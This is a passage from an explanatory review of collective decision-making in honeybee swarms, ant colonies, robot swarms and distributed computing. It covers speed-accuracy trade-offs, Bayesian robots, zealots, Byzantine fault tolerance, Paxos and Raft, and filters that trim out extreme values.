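Researchers have directly observed the behaviour that the equations describe. Scouts dance more for better sites, lose interest, recruit others and send stop signals mainly to scouts that favour rival sites. But Pais and colleagues assumed how the rates of discovery, recruitment and abandonment depend on a site's value, and compared their results with real swarms only qualitatively.

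The strength of the stop signal also differs between models. Pais and colleagues kept it the same for all sites, while Reina and colleagues made it proportional to the quality of the sender's site. The 2012 experiment does not show which is right because its two boxes were identical.

The timing of stop signals in a swarm suggests that they end dances. Of 525 signals recorded in 109 dances, far more came near the end of a dance than expected by chance, even in long dances. Seeley and colleagues argue that if signals and endings had simply both become more likely with time, long dances would have received many signals midway. The argument is reasonable, but the researchers did not block the signals or deliver artificial ones, so it remains unclear whether a swarm without them would deadlock.

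Studies of foraging bees support the effect on individual dancers. *Honey Bee Inhibitory Signaling Is Tuned to Threat Severity* found the same bunching of signals near the ends of dances in an Asian species, *Apis cerana*. According to *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size*, one signal seldom stops a dance, but the effects of several add up. The change with colony size described in that title suggests that σ may differ between colonies, in which case a single value would not describe the species.

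Value sensitivity has the weakest support. Pais and colleagues cite the swarms that chose a good box over four mediocre ones, and say these swarms were presumably deadlocked among the mediocre boxes until scouts found the good one. In Seeley and Buhrman's simpler explanation of the same trials, scouts dance weakly for mediocre sites, so support for those sites builds slowly and a better site has time to overtake them. Their earlier trials fit this explanation too. When they spoiled the 40-litre box by enlarging its entrance, one swarm set off for the 15-litre box within an hour, as one would expect if the dancers for the small box no longer had competition.

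The two explanations make different predictions for a swarm that has found two identical mediocre boxes and nothing else. Under slow recruitment, the swarm should take longer to decide than with two excellent boxes but still reach a quorum. Under value sensitivity, support should level off at an even split, and artificial stop signals should break the deadlock.

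## Can a group be both fast and accurate, and can it change its mind?

Swarms face a speed-accuracy trade-off. A swarm can decide quickly if its members copy the first reports they hear, but its decision is only as accurate as those reports. Suppose 101 robots must choose between two sites, and each robot's own measurements favour the better site 60 per cent of the time. If everyone copies the first robot to report, the swarm is right 60 per cent of the time. If everyone follows the majority of the first three, it is right 64.8 per cent of the time. If all 101 measure independently and then vote, it is right about 98 per cent of the time, but the vote has to wait for the slowest robot. A robot that copies too early adds no information of its own, so an early error spreads before later measurements can correct it.

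### Ants in a hurry

Franks, Dornhaus and colleagues (2003), in *Speed versus Accuracy in Collective Decision Making*, compared how rock ant colonies choose a nest in benign and harsh conditions. In harsh conditions the colonies decided sooner and were less discriminating. They had found all the alternative nests before they began to move, so their mistakes came from poor judgement, not a failure to search. The ants had lowered their quorum, so the colony started carrying its members to a nest after fewer ants had accepted it.

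In *Speed cohesion trade offs in collective decision making in ants*, researchers varied how urgently 32 rock ant colonies had to move while holding the colonies' accuracy constant. The colonies could decide quickly and lose social cohesion, or decide slowly and stay together.

Some colonies seem to escape the trade-off between speed and accuracy. Stroeymeyt, Giurfa and Franks (2010), in *Improving Decision Speed, Accuracy and Group Cohesion through Early Information Gathering*, found that rock ants that had already gathered information about their surroundings decided faster, chose more accurately and stayed more cohesive. Arguably, these colonies had spent the time earlier, by exploring before they needed to move. In *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* (2026), colonies chose more accurately when the nests differed in more ways, and took no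 longer. But the extra differences made the choice easier, and the trade-off applies to choices of the same difficulty.

More scouts may also help. In *Computational model of collective nest selection by ants with heterogeneous acceptance thresholds*, simulated colonies of 100 ants became both faster and more accurate as the proportion of scouts rose, but with other parameter values there was still a trade-off between speed and accuracy.

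### How many neighbours should a robot consult?

Choosing a decision rule for a robot swarm involves the same trade-off between speed and accuracy. In 2015, Valentini and colleagues used mean-field equations to compare majority rule with the weighted voter model. With the Kilobots' settings and two neighbours per robot, majority rule was 1.61 times as fast, and in extreme cases it was up to a thousand times as fast. But majority rule, unlike the weighted voter model, leads a very large swarm to the better site only if enough robots favour that site at the start.

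This threshold changes with the number of neighbours. The table gives the values that follow from the team's equations when one site is twice as good as the other.

| Neighbours consulted | Starting share the better site needs in order to win |
|---|---|
| 2 | 26 per cent |
| 3 | 33 per cent |
| 4 | 30 per cent |
| 8 | 33 per cent |

A larger sample reflects the current majority more reliably, whether that majority is right or wrong, so the minority is less likely to win a vote. Sampling three neighbours works worse than sampling four because the robot's own vote brings the total to four, which allows ties. In a tie the robot keeps its opinion, which favours whichever side is ahead.

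The Kilobot experiments confirmed only the gain in speed, because the robots chose correctly in every run, regardless of how many opinions they could count. The evidence for the loss of accuracy comes from the equations, as does the whole comparison with the weighted voter model. The team did not make that comparison on robots because it could have run only a few trials.

Reina, Njougouo and colleagues (2023), in *Studying speed-accuracy trade-offs in best-of-n collective decision-making*, put majority rule and the weighted voter model into one model. Its "pooling error" α measures how badly agents add up their neighbours' votes. It is 0 for majority rule, 1 for the weighted voter model, and above 1 for agents that pay less attention to votes. Let Q be the worse option's quality divided by the better one's. If a small share, a, of the group favours the better option, its supporters cast about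 a/Q of the votes, and an agent adopts that option with a probability of about αa/Q. Support therefore grows from a tiny minority if α is greater than Q. By the same reasoning, a tiny minority for the worse option grows if α is greater than 1/Q.

With Q = 0.9, the better option wins from any starting point if α lies between 0.9 and 1.11. Below that range, the group decides faster but can choose the worse option. Above it, the group never agrees, because whichever option is in the minority keeps regaining support. Simulations with 500 agents matched these predictions.

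The team then studied uneven networks, in which most agents have few neighbours and a few have many. Groups on sparser networks were more accurate and slightly slower, but the gain in accuracy nearly vanished once every agent had at least three neighbours. This is because of majority rule. If an agent has two neighbours, one for each option, it hears more often from the supporter of the better option, so that option wins the tie. An agent with three neighbours needs two of them to support the better option before it will choose it, unless that option is more than twice as good.

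In simulated rings, where each agent was linked to those nearest it, groups decided both faster and more accurately when each agent had fewer neighbours. The equations did not predict this because they assume a well-mixed group, but a ring keeps neighbours together. All the network results come from equations and simulations.

### Measuring first and talking later

Another way to limit early errors is for robots to stay silent at first. *Simple individual behavioural rules for improving the collective behaviours of robot swarms* (Talamali, 2020) tested this in simulated swarms of 200 Kilobots that used cross-inhibition to choose among up to 12 sites. One site had quality 10 and the others 9. When robots interacted 100 times as strongly as they explored, the swarm always reached a decision but chose the wrong site more than half the time. Support for the sites that robots happened to find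 first spread through the swarm before any robot had found the best one.

Talamali then had each robot wait before advertising, for a time inversely proportional to its site's quality. If the wait for a site of quality 10 is 50 minutes, it is 55.6 minutes for a site of quality 9, so supporters of the best site get a head start. In a simulation without physical space, this made every decision correct. In a physics-based simulation with six sites, the swarm chose correctly at least 93 per cent of the time at every level of measurement noise, if no other site had more than 90 per cent of the best site's quality.

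The same simulations also tested a method that Valentini and colleagues had argued against, in which robots compare quality estimates directly. It was the fastest method but the least accurate, because a single overestimate could spread through the swarm. The silent period is also hard to set, because its right length depends on the size of the environment, the noise and the difficulty of the choice, which the designer usually does not know in advance.

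### Robots that keep a running probability

Under the rules described so far, a robot either favours an option or does not, and it has no measure of how sure it should be. In the Bayesian approach, a robot keeps a probability, updates it with each piece of evidence, and decides when the probability reaches a set level. Ebert, Gauci and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Bayes Bots* to find the more common colour on a floor.

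Each robot keeps two counts, w for white and b for black. Its belief about the white share f is a Beta distribution, a standard probability distribution for an unknown proportion:

f ~ Beta(w, b).

The robot adds 1 to w when it observes white and 1 to b when it observes black. It also counts the colours its neighbours broadcast. If both counts start at 1, every value of f is equally likely at first.

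Suppose a robot has recorded five white observations and two black ones, so w = 6 and b = 3. The probability that the floor is mostly white equals the chance of at most w − 1 = 5 heads in w + b − 1 = 8 fair coin tosses, which is 219/256, or 85.5 per cent. A neighbour then broadcasts "white", which raises w to 7. The probability is now the chance of at most six heads in nine tosses, which is 466/512, or 91.0 per cent. If the threshold is 90 per cent, the robot decides for white.

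The starting counts control how cautious the robot is. If both had started at 5, as though it had already seen four tiles of each colour, the same eight observations would give only 83.4 per cent and the robot would continue.

Ebert and colleagues simulated 100 Kilobots in an arena 2.4 metres square, with floors between 52 and 80 per cent white. They compared the method with a benchmark that guarantees 90 per cent accuracy on the hardest floor. By the benchmark's formula, the swarm needs about 2,400 independent observations on a floor that is 52 per cent white, but only about seven on one that is 80 per cent white. The benchmark's duration is fixed in advance for the hardest floor, so it took about 7.5 hours on every floor. Bayesian robots decided much sooner on easy floors, and on the hardest floor they matched the benchmark's accuracy in less time with many settings.

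On the hardest floor, the robots did well only with positive feedback, in which a robot that has decided broadcasts its decision instead of its latest observation. Without it, accuracy stayed below 70 per cent, and in many settings some robots were still undecided after 14 hours. With it, the slowest swarms finished in under five hours. Robots also did better when they took fewer observations, farther apart, because successive readings from the same tile add little information.

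A threshold of 90 per cent does not mean that the swarm is right 90 per cent of the time, because the calculation treats all observations as independent. Nearby readings are not independent, and with positive feedback the calculation counts a neighbour's repeated decision as new evidence each time.

Siemensma, Chiu and colleagues (2024) tested the method in ten runs on real robots and 100 in simulation, reported in *Collective Bayesian Decision-Making in a Swarm of Miniaturized Robots for Surface Inspection*. A follow-up simulation study, *Optimization of Collective Bayesian Decision-Making in a Swarm of Miniaturized Vibration-Sensing Robots* (2024), found that a milder "soft feedback" sped up decisions without reducing accuracy.

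Sharing more information is not always better, though. In *Bayesian Decentralized Decision-making for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), Aguirre, Atasoy Bingöl and colleagues had 50 simulated robots find the safer of two areas where dangerous events happened at random. Each robot estimated the average time between events from the number it had seen and the total time it had waited, so five events in 120,000 time steps gave 120,000/(5 + 1) = 20,000. It formed an opinion once its 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two areas no longer overlapped.

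When robots shared only their opinions and followed the majority, all 64 runs ended in the correct consensus. In the easier environment, where one area was twice as dangerous as the other, this took about 1.9 million steps on average. When robots also averaged their estimates with their neighbours', every robot in most runs had an opinion after about 400,000 steps, and the swarm agreed soon afterwards. But some swarms chose the more dangerous area, because a few unlucky early observations had shaped the estimates of robots that had not yet seen much themselves. Robots that did not communicate also got the right answer, but took longer.

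### Why a group that agrees can get stuck

An accurate decision can become wrong if the options change. Once every member of a swarm that decides by copying agrees, there is no other opinion left to copy. In the Kilobots' cycle, each robot also explores only the site it favours, so no robot would discover that the rejected site had become the better one. Researchers call this lock-in, and it also affected the ants that kept using the longer branch after experimenters added a shorter one.

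Bayesian robots can get stuck on an outdated choice even though they keep collecting evidence. Suppose a robot has counted 700 white and 300 black tiles when the floor changes from 70 per cent white to 30 per cent white. The black count now gains on the white count by an average of 0.4 per observation, so the robot needs another 1,000 observations just to become undecided. Bayes Bots made decisions irreversible by design, and positive feedback reinforced them.

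Ant colonies can change their minds. BIO5's page on the biologist Anna R Dornhaus describes a study in which rock ants kept surveying their surroundings after moving into a nest they had chosen in a hurry. Colonies left an intact nest when they found a sufficiently better one.

### Why shorter communication range can help

In *When less is more*, Talamali, Saha and colleagues (2021) studied robots that had to agree on the best site currently available and revise their choice when conditions changed. The robots adapted better when their communication range was shorter, even though more communication might seem the obvious way to spread news of a change.

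When a robot first finds a new and better site, almost every other robot still favours the old one, so if the discoverer copies a neighbour, it nearly always goes back to the old opinion before it has convinced anyone. A robot with no neighbours in range keeps its new opinion and has time to spread it. If robots are scattered at random and have one neighbour on average, a robot is alone about 37 per cent of the time. Doubling the range raises the average to four neighbours, and a robot is then alone only about 2 per cent of the time. With a short range, the discoverer also meets few robots at once, so a small local group can adopt the new opinion before the majority reaches the group.

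Spacing robots farther apart has a similar effect, because it also reduces the number of links. The result held for several variants of the voter model, including one in which a robot compares its site with another it encounters and one in which robots gradually discard old beliefs. The 2021 study supports it with equations, simulations and experiments with 50 Kilobots, whereas most results on changing environments rest on simulation alone. But the communication range can be too short, as it was for the sparsely spread Kilobots that followed a honeybee rule.

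### Keeping some disagreement

A swarm can also avoid lock-in if it never agrees completely. Aguirre and colleagues cite work by Prasetyo and colleagues that used two methods to prevent full agreement when the qualities of two sites change abruptly. In one, a few stubborn robots never change their opinion, so some robots always visit each site. In the other, robots occasionally switch opinion at random.

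In the weighted voter model, random switching prevents full agreement but lets a swarm change its mind. Suppose that advertising is brief, one site is twice as good as the other, and in each round a robot picks an opinion at random 10 per cent of the time. The swarm then settles at about 90.5 per cent for the better site instead of 100 per cent. If the sites swap qualities, the other 9.5 per cent now favour the better one, and their share grows to about 21, 36 and 52 per cent over the next three rounds. Without random switching, a swarm in full agreement would never change its choice. A migrating swarm, however, might not be able to tolerate the dissent.

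### Detecting that something has changed

Robots can instead agree fully but check for signs that their evidence is out of date. *Lightweight Change Detection for Adaptive Collective Perception in Dynamic Environments* (Siemensma, Travassos and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check to Bayes Bots and removes the positive feedback because it causes lock-in.

Each robot keeps two running sums, one for an increase in the white share and one for a decrease. For a decrease, each observation C (1 for white, 0 for black) changes the sum S to

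max(0, S + f̂ − C − δ),

where f̂ is the robot's current estimate of the white share and δ is a small allowance, set to 0.05. While the floor stays the same, the sum tends to shrink by 0.05 per observation and remains near zero. If the floor goes from 70 to 30 per cent white, the sum grows by about 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.35 per observation. With a threshold of 10, the robot would notice after about 29 observations, clear its counts and start again. By the team's calibration, a false alarm at this threshold would occur only about once in 1,400 observations.

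The researchers compared this method with two earlier ones in 100 simulated runs per setting. One earlier method caps the robot's confidence so that it can fall again quickly, and the other stores every observation and searches the record for a break. The table shows the results for five robots that could all communicate with one another.

| Method | Average delay, 70 to 30 per cent white | True alarms | Average delay, 55 to 45 per cent white | Changes detected | True alarms |
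|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running sums | 20 seconds | 65 per cent | 131 seconds | 88 per cent | 52 per cent |
| Capped confidence | 93 seconds | 61 per cent | 269 seconds | 80 per cent | 33 per cent |
| Stored observations | 21 seconds | 20 per cent | 93 seconds | 98 per cent | 13 per cent |

The speed-accuracy trade-off also applies here, since a more sensitive detector reacts faster but raises more false alarms. When robots could communicate only over short distances, the method that stores observations gave the fewest false alarms. But it needs 82 kilobytes for 600 observations, more than a Kilobot's 32 kilobytes of memory, while the running sums need only about 40 bytes.

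Running sums can miss small changes because the estimate f̂ keeps including new observations after the change and drifts towards the new value. They can also raise false alarms when the tiles form stripes or larger patches, even if the proportion of white stays the same. The researchers reduced these errors by having robots take readings farther apart when successive ones looked too similar. They tested this only in simulation.

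### Can part of the swarm decide for the rest?

If a decision does not need every robot, the others can do something else. Fuady, Tarapore and Soorati (2025), in *SubCDM*, tested this with 100 simulated robots on a floor that was between 34 and 48 per cent black. A small subset used the weighted voter model to decide which colour was more common, and recruited more robots if its members could not agree.

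In the version without a leader, each robot adjusts its probability of joining the subset according to the disagreement around it. The robot's confidence that the swarm agrees starts at 1, falls by 1 per cent of its value whenever the robot hears a contrary opinion, and rises when it hears a matching one. Each time confidence drops by 0.05, the probability of joining rises by 0.1. Six contrary opinions in a row are enough for the first increase.

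The subset was about as accurate as the whole swarm but slower, and it grew as the floor got closer to an even mix. The comparison is inexact because the whole swarm had to hold an 80 per cent majority for 30 seconds, while the subsets followed other stopping rules. The remaining robots had to relay messages between members of the subset, so they were not entirely free.

Fuady and colleagues also tried a version in which one robot acts as a leader. The leader recruits the robots nearest to it, collects their opinions and enlarges the subset until two sizes in a row give the same answer. The subset stayed clustered in parts of the arena, and this version coped poorly when the leader broke down. When each robot had a 10 per cent chance of a temporary fault, the leaderless version lost 11 per cent of its decision-makers, about as many as the faults alone would remove.

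## What can stubborn, faulty or dishonest members do to a decision?

A few stubborn robots can help a swarm respond when its options change, but they can also determine its decision or prevent it from reaching one. A zealot is an agent that spreads its opinion and never changes it. A robot can become a zealot by accident if its program freezes while its transmitter keeps repeating an old opinion.

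### Zealots in the voter model

In the ordinary voter model, an opinion with one supporter in 100 has a 1 per cent chance of taking over the group. If that supporter is a zealot and no zealot opposes it, the opinion always wins eventually, because full agreement with the zealot is the only state that copying cannot change. In a well-mixed group of 100, where each agent updates on average once per unit of time, the expected number of opponents falls by about 1 per cent per unit and takes about 455 units to drop from 99 to below one.

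In an infinite group, the effect of one biased agent depends on the network. In *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?*, Mobilia studied a biased agent on a grid. Its neighbours could sway it, but it kept returning to its favoured opinion. In a row or on a two-dimensional grid, every agent eventually came to share that opinion. On a three-dimensional grid, the biased agent's influence faded with distance. With one setting of the bias and an even split at the start, an agent about three steps away ended up sharing its opinion only 51.7 per cent of the time. Tracing an agent's opinion back through the agents that passed it on gives a random walk. In one or two dimensions, this walk is certain to reach the biased agent eventually, but in three it may never do so.

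*On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) studies groups with zealots on both sides, which makes full agreement impossible. In a well-mixed group, the average split matches the split among the zealots. If three zealots favour A and one favours B in a group of 1,000, A has 75 per cent support on average, whatever the other 996 agents favoured at first.

Support also fluctuates around this average. With one zealot on each side of a large group, every split is equally likely in the long run. One option or the other has a majority of at least 90 per cent about a fifth of the time, but the majority does not last. With eight zealots on each side, such majorities occur less than 0.01 per cent of the time. The size of the fluctuations depends on the number of zealots, not their share of the group. Fifty zealots on each side keep the split close to even, with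 a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, whether the group has ten thousand members or a million.

Groups whose members consult several neighbours can tolerate some zealots. *Opinion dynamics* describes one such model, in which a group with few zealots usually leans strongly to one side or the other, but above a critical number of zealots it fluctuates around a single mixed state.

### Three disturbances, one equation

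In *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*, Zakir, Carletti and colleagues showed that zealots have the same average effect as robots sometimes trusting their own readings over their neighbours' opinions, or an attacker altering messages. In all three cases, robots act on some information that does not reflect what the group thinks. Two numbers describe the disturbance: η is the probability that an update uses such information, and ηₐ is the share of that information that favours option A.

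| Disturbance | η | ηₐ |
|---|---|---|
| Zealots | Zealots' share of the swarm | Share of zealots that favour A |
| Own readings | How often a robot uses its own reading | How often such a reading points to A |
| Altered messages | Share of messages that an attacker alters | Share of altered messages that favour A |

If robots copy one another directly, as in the weighted voter model, the share a of ordinary robots that favour A changes at the rate

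da/dt = (1 − η)(q_A − q_B)a(1 − a) + η(ηₐ − a),

where q_A and q_B are the qualities of the two options. The first term moves the swarm towards the better option, and the second moves it towards the mix in the disturbance. If the options are equally good, only the second term remains and a settles at ηₐ. This is the result for zealots on both sides.

If A has quality 1, B has quality 0.92, and five robots in 100 are zealots for B, then η is 0.05, ηₐ is 0, and a settles at 1 − 0.05/(0.95 × 0.08), or about 0.34. Only about a third of the ordinary robots then favour A, the better option. If B's quality were 0.5, 89 per cent would favour A.

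Under cross-inhibition, some robots are uncommitted at any time. When both options have quality 1 and equal numbers of zealots, the uncommitted share u in the team's equations settles at η/(2(1 − η)), and the product of the two camps' shares is u². The table shows the results for the ordinary robots.

| Zealots per 100 robots, half on each side | Direct copying | Cross-inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 per cent each | 94 per cent for one option, under 1 per cent for the other, the rest uncommitted |
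| 20 | 50 per cent each | 86 per cent, 2 per cent, the rest uncommitted |
| 30 | 50 per cent each | 72 per cent, 6 per cent, the rest uncommitted |
| 40 | 50 per cent each | One third each, one third uncommitted |

Cross-inhibition produces a clear choice until 40 per cent of the updates are unreliable. The limit falls to about 17 per cent if robots that use their own readings switch to the other option without first becoming uncommitted.

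When the five zealots support the worse option, which has quality 0.92, a swarm that starts evenly split moves entirely to the worse option, but a swarm that already favours the better option stays with it, at about 94 per cent support.

### The runs with 50 Kilobots

The team tested both rules on 50 Kilobots in an arena one metre square, with a floor of red and blue cells that sent messages to the robots above them. Half the robots initially favoured each colour. The disturbance came from robots sometimes adopting the colour of the cell beneath them instead of polling a neighbour.

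The better colour covered 30 or 50 per cent of the cells, and the worse colour was 0.66 or 0.92 times as good. The researchers tested two rules three times in each of these four settings, making 24 runs. A run ended when 70 per cent of the robots had favoured one colour for a minute, or after 20 minutes.

The final shares followed the pattern in the equations and in simulations of 100 robots. Some robots got stuck at the walls, which probably explains the small deviations near full agreement. Three runs per setting are enough to confirm the general pattern but not the exact limits in the next table, which come from equations and simulations.

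| Condition | Direct copying | Cross-inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | Usually more accurate, but slower in larger swarms | Fast at every size, but sometimes picks the worse of two similar options |
| Mild disturbance, similar options | Weak majority or deadlock once η passes about 0.05 (quality ratio 0.92) or 0.1 (ratio 0.82) | Clear majority, sometimes for the worse option |
| Strong disturbance | Deadlock, or drift towards whatever the disturbance favours | Deadlock above η of about 0.4, or 0.17 if robots switch directly |
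| More than three options | Rarely a large majority if there is any disturbance | Clear majority, but the limit on η falls as options are added |

Some disturbance can even make cross-inhibition more accurate. Without it, a swarm can get stuck on the worse option. A moderate level of disturbance (η) makes that state unstable, so the swarm moves to the better option.

The two rules suit different jobs. If robots report to a human operator, a slim majority is a useful sign that the options are close. Robots that have to act without an operator, for example to choose which chemical spill to contain first, may do better with a quick decision that is occasionally wrong.

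No robot in the experiment was a zealot, and nobody altered any messages. The argument for treating those disturbances alike relies on mean-field equations, which the team warns may hide differences between them in small or spread-out swarms. For example, a zealot stuck in a corner reaches only the robots that pass it, while an attacker might alter messages everywhere.

### Three agents and one liar

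A zealot gives everyone the same message, but a Byzantine agent may behave in any way, so it can tell different members different things. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, which imagines generals around a city who have to agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors.

*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) deals with agents that each hold a private value, such as a clock reading, and can send messages to one another directly. Every honest agent has to end up with the same list of everybody's values. The entries for honest agents must be correct, but the entry for a liar can be anything, as long as all the honest agents record the same thing. Honest agents that then apply the same average or vote to the list agree exactly.

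With N agents, of which up to B may lie, this is possible if and only if N ≥ 3B + 1. The smallest case that fails is three agents with one liar. Consider what agents A and B record for agent C in three situations:

1. C is honest and its value is 1. B is the liar and tells A that C said 2. A has to record 1, because C is honest.
2. C is honest and its value is 2. A is the liar and tells B that C said 1. B has to record 2.
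3. C is the liar. It tells A that its value is 1 and tells B that it is 2, and A and B pass on what they heard.

In the third situation, A receives the same messages as in the first and so records 1, while B receives the same messages as in the second and so records 2. The two honest agents therefore disagree. Extra rounds of messages do not help, because C can keep sending each of them messages that match the situation it appears to be in. The same argument applies to any larger group in which N is 3B or less, because one can divide the agents into three camps of at most B members and let each camp play the part of one agent.

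This surprised engineers. Before Pease and colleagues published the proof, they had generally assumed that three processors could cope with one faulty one.

Adding a fourth agent solves the problem. Every agent sends its value to the others, and in a second round each passes on what it heard. An honest agent then has three reports about every other agent and takes the majority. Suppose C lies and sends 1 to A, 2 to B and 2 to D. After the second round, A, B and D each have the reports 1, 2 and 2, so they all record 2. If C sends three different values, A, B and D find no majority and all record the same default value. If C is honest and D lies about what C said, A and B still have two correct reports out of three.

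The general procedure for tolerating B liars needs B + 1 rounds. Agents pass on everything they heard in the round before, so the amount of information grows by a factor of roughly N per round. In principle, 100 robots could tolerate 33 liars, but this would take 34 rounds in which every robot can reach every other.

When agents can talk only to some of the others, the network must also be well connected. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, cite the result that the number of liars, B, must be less than half the network's connectivity, which is the smallest number of agents whose removal would split the network. A ring has a connectivity of 2, so it cannot tolerate even one liar, whatever its size.

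Signed messages remove the need for 3B + 1 agents. If a liar cannot alter what it passes on without others noticing, two agents who received different values from C, say 1 and 2, can show each other the messages C signed. Both then know that C has lied and record the default. Pease and colleagues proved that with such signatures honest agents can agree on one list however many liars there are. If the agents then vote, honest agents must still be the majority, which takes at least 2B + 1 agents.

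All of these procedures assume that the receiver of a message can tell who sent it. The Kilobots that chose between two sites gave themselves random identification numbers, so a dishonest one could have given itself several and voted more than once.

### When a silent member may only be slow

The procedures above also run in rounds, so an agent can tell when a message is missing. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that without clocks or limits on message delay, no deterministic procedure can guarantee a decision if a single member may crash, even if nobody lies.

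In one model of agreement, each agent starts with 0 or 1 and all have to choose the same value. Every message eventually arrives, but it can take any amount of time. The group is undecided if both outcomes are still possible, depending on the order in which messages arrive.

Some starting positions must be undecided. If every starting position fixed the outcome, we could start from one that leads to 0 and change one agent's value at a time until we reached one that leads to 1. At some step, changing a single agent's value would change the outcome. If that agent crashed before sending anything, the other agents could not tell whether its value had been changed. They would still have to decide, so they would choose the same value in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that the two positions lead to different outcomes.

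An undecided group can also stay undecided after any given message arrives, as long as the right other messages arrive first. Otherwise, at some point the outcome would depend on which of two messages arrived first. If the messages go to different agents, their order makes no difference, because both orders lead to the same state. If they go to the same agent, that agent might fall silent right after receiving them. The others would then have to decide without knowing the order, so they would choose the same value either way.

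Fischer and colleagues repeated this step for each agent in turn to construct a run in which every message arrives, no agent crashes, and nobody ever decides. A group can get stuck like this because it cannot tell a crashed member from a slow one. If it waits for a silent member, it may wait for ever, but if it goes ahead, that member may only have been slow and about to act on the opposite value.

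The theorem shows that endless indecision is possible, not that it is likely. To get around it, Fischer and colleagues suggested either making more realistic assumptions about timing or requiring a decision only with probability 1. With timeouts, members treat any member that has been silent too long as crashed. With randomness, members that cannot agree toss coins, and sooner or later the coins match. Five members tossing fair coins all get the same result once in 16 rounds on average.

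Swarms that decide by copying also avoid the theorem, because their members choose whom to copy at random and no robot ever has to make a final commitment. The drawback is that no robot can be certain that the swarm has decided.

### Why Paxos and Raft elect a leader

Data centres need several computers to keep identical records even if some of them crash. They commonly use Paxos or a similar procedure. Lamport (2001), in *Paxos Made Simple*, describes how members choose one value:

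1. A proposer picks a number and asks a majority of the members to promise to ignore proposals with lower numbers. Each member that promises also reports the highest-numbered proposal it has already accepted, if any.
2. If a majority promises, the proposer asks members to accept its proposal. It has to use the value from the highest-numbered proposal reported to it, and may pick its own value only if nobody reported one.

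The group has chosen a value once a majority has accepted the same proposal. Any two majorities share at least one member, so a later proposer always learns of the chosen value and must propose it again.

In Paxos, two proposers can block each other. Suppose one obtains promises for proposal 1, but before it can ask for acceptance, another obtains promises for proposal 2. The members now ignore proposal 1, so the first proposer tries again with proposal 3, which blocks proposal 2, and this can continue forever. To prevent this, the group elects one member as the only proposer. By the Fischer-Lynch-Paterson theorem, a reliable election has to use randomness or real time. If the election fails and two members both propose, the group may lose time, but it will not choose two different values.

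*In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) presents Raft, which was designed to be easier to follow than Paxos and gives the leader a larger role. The leader sends all new entries to the other servers. Raft divides time into terms, each with at most one leader. The leader sends regular signals, and a server that receives nothing from it for a while stands for election. Each server votes for at most one candidate per term, and a candidate needs votes from a majority of all the servers to win.

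If several servers stood for election at the same moment, they could split the vote again and again. Each server waits for a random time before it stands, such as 150 to 300 milliseconds, so one usually wins before the others start. A cluster of five servers keeps working after two have crashed. Faulty clocks or long delays can stop the cluster from making progress but cannot make its records inconsistent.

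These systems have a temporary leader, which any up-to-date server can replace. The leader coordinates the other members during its term, so the group is not leaderless. Harvard lecture notes on Paxos describe the arrangement as using majorities for safety, leaders for progress and stable leaders for efficiency.

A group of 100 servers running Raft can survive 49 crashes, but Raft does not protect against members that lie. Without signed messages, no group of 100 can guarantee agreement if more than 33 members are Byzantine, meaning that they may behave arbitrarily, for example by telling different members different things.

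### Trimming extreme values

Agents that have to agree on a number can limit a liar's influence without knowing which of them is lying. In 1986, Dolev and colleagues proposed that each agent drop the B lowest and B highest values it receives before calculating a new one, where B is the largest number of liars the group must tolerate.

Suppose four honest sensors read 10, 11, 12 and 13, and a fifth falsely reports 50. The average of all five is 19.2, while the honest average is 11.5. Dropping the lowest and highest values leaves 11, 12 and 13, which average 12, so this filter removes most of the error.

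A liar that sends different values to different agents also does limited harm. If it sends 50 to two of the honest sensors and 0 to the other two, the first pair calculates 12 and the second pair 11. The honest values were 3 apart and are now 1 apart. Repeated rounds bring them closer, so the agents reach approximate agreement. This works because at most B values are false, so any false value that survives the trimming lies between two honest ones.

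LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues developed a protocol of this kind for networks in which agents hear only from their neighbours (*Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, 2013). Their earlier paper, *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries* (2012), assumes that the liars know the whole network and the other agents' intentions, while honest agents use only local information.

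Anand and Pappas restate a demanding condition that the network must meet. If any group of up to B agents is set aside, then for any two separate camps among the rest, at least one camp must have a member who hears from at least B + 1 agents outside its own camp, not counting those set aside. Otherwise, every member of both camps can trim away all outside opinions.

The filter can then prevent agreement even if every agent is honest. For example, suppose B is 1 and ten agents form two camps of five, where each agent hears the other four in its camp and one agent in the other camp. The first camp holds the value 10 and the second holds 20. Each agent in the first camp receives four 10s and one 20, drops the 20 as the highest value, and stays at 10. The second camp stays at 20 for the same reason. This network has a connectivity of 5, which is enough for agents that relay messages to tolerate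 two liars, but the filter uses no relayed messages.

Checking the condition is slow because it means going through the possible ways of dividing the agents, and 20 agents can be sorted into four groups in about a trillion ways. Anand and Pappas could check every division for one fixed network, but the links in a moving swarm keep changing.

A liar can get past the filter by staying inside the honest range. In the example above, a false report of 12.9 survives the trimming, and the result is 11.97 instead of 11.5. Whatever the liar does, the filter keeps the result within the honest range, here between 10 and 13. This protects well if the honest readings are close together, but very little if they range from 0 to 100. Anand and Pappas also tried the filter on language-model agents, where the liars pushed towards the extremes, so their reports were easy to trim.

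Trimming also requires values that have an order. A swarm choosing between separate nest sites has no highest or lowest opinion to drop.

### Excluding bad members with a blockchain

Robots could also try to exclude liars altogether, for example with a blockchain, a shared record that every member stores and no single member can rewrite. Suppose a swarm has to estimate the share of black tiles on a floor. Each robot starts with a few digital tokens and must spend one whenever it contributes a reading. A program on the blockchain gives tokens back to robots whose readings fit the others'. A robot that keeps reporting false values runs out of tokens and can no longer influence the estimate.

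Tokens would also make false identities less useful, because a new identity would have none to spend. But the robots would have to store the record, exchange it when they meet, and agree on its latest version, which is itself a consensus problem. A growing record would eventually exceed a Kilobot's 32 kilobytes of memory. Judging a contribution by how well it fits the others has the same weakness as trimming. A robot that lies only slightly can keep its tokens, and if most robots share the same fault, the accurate ones appear dishonest.

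## How does a group divide tasks when nobody hands them out?

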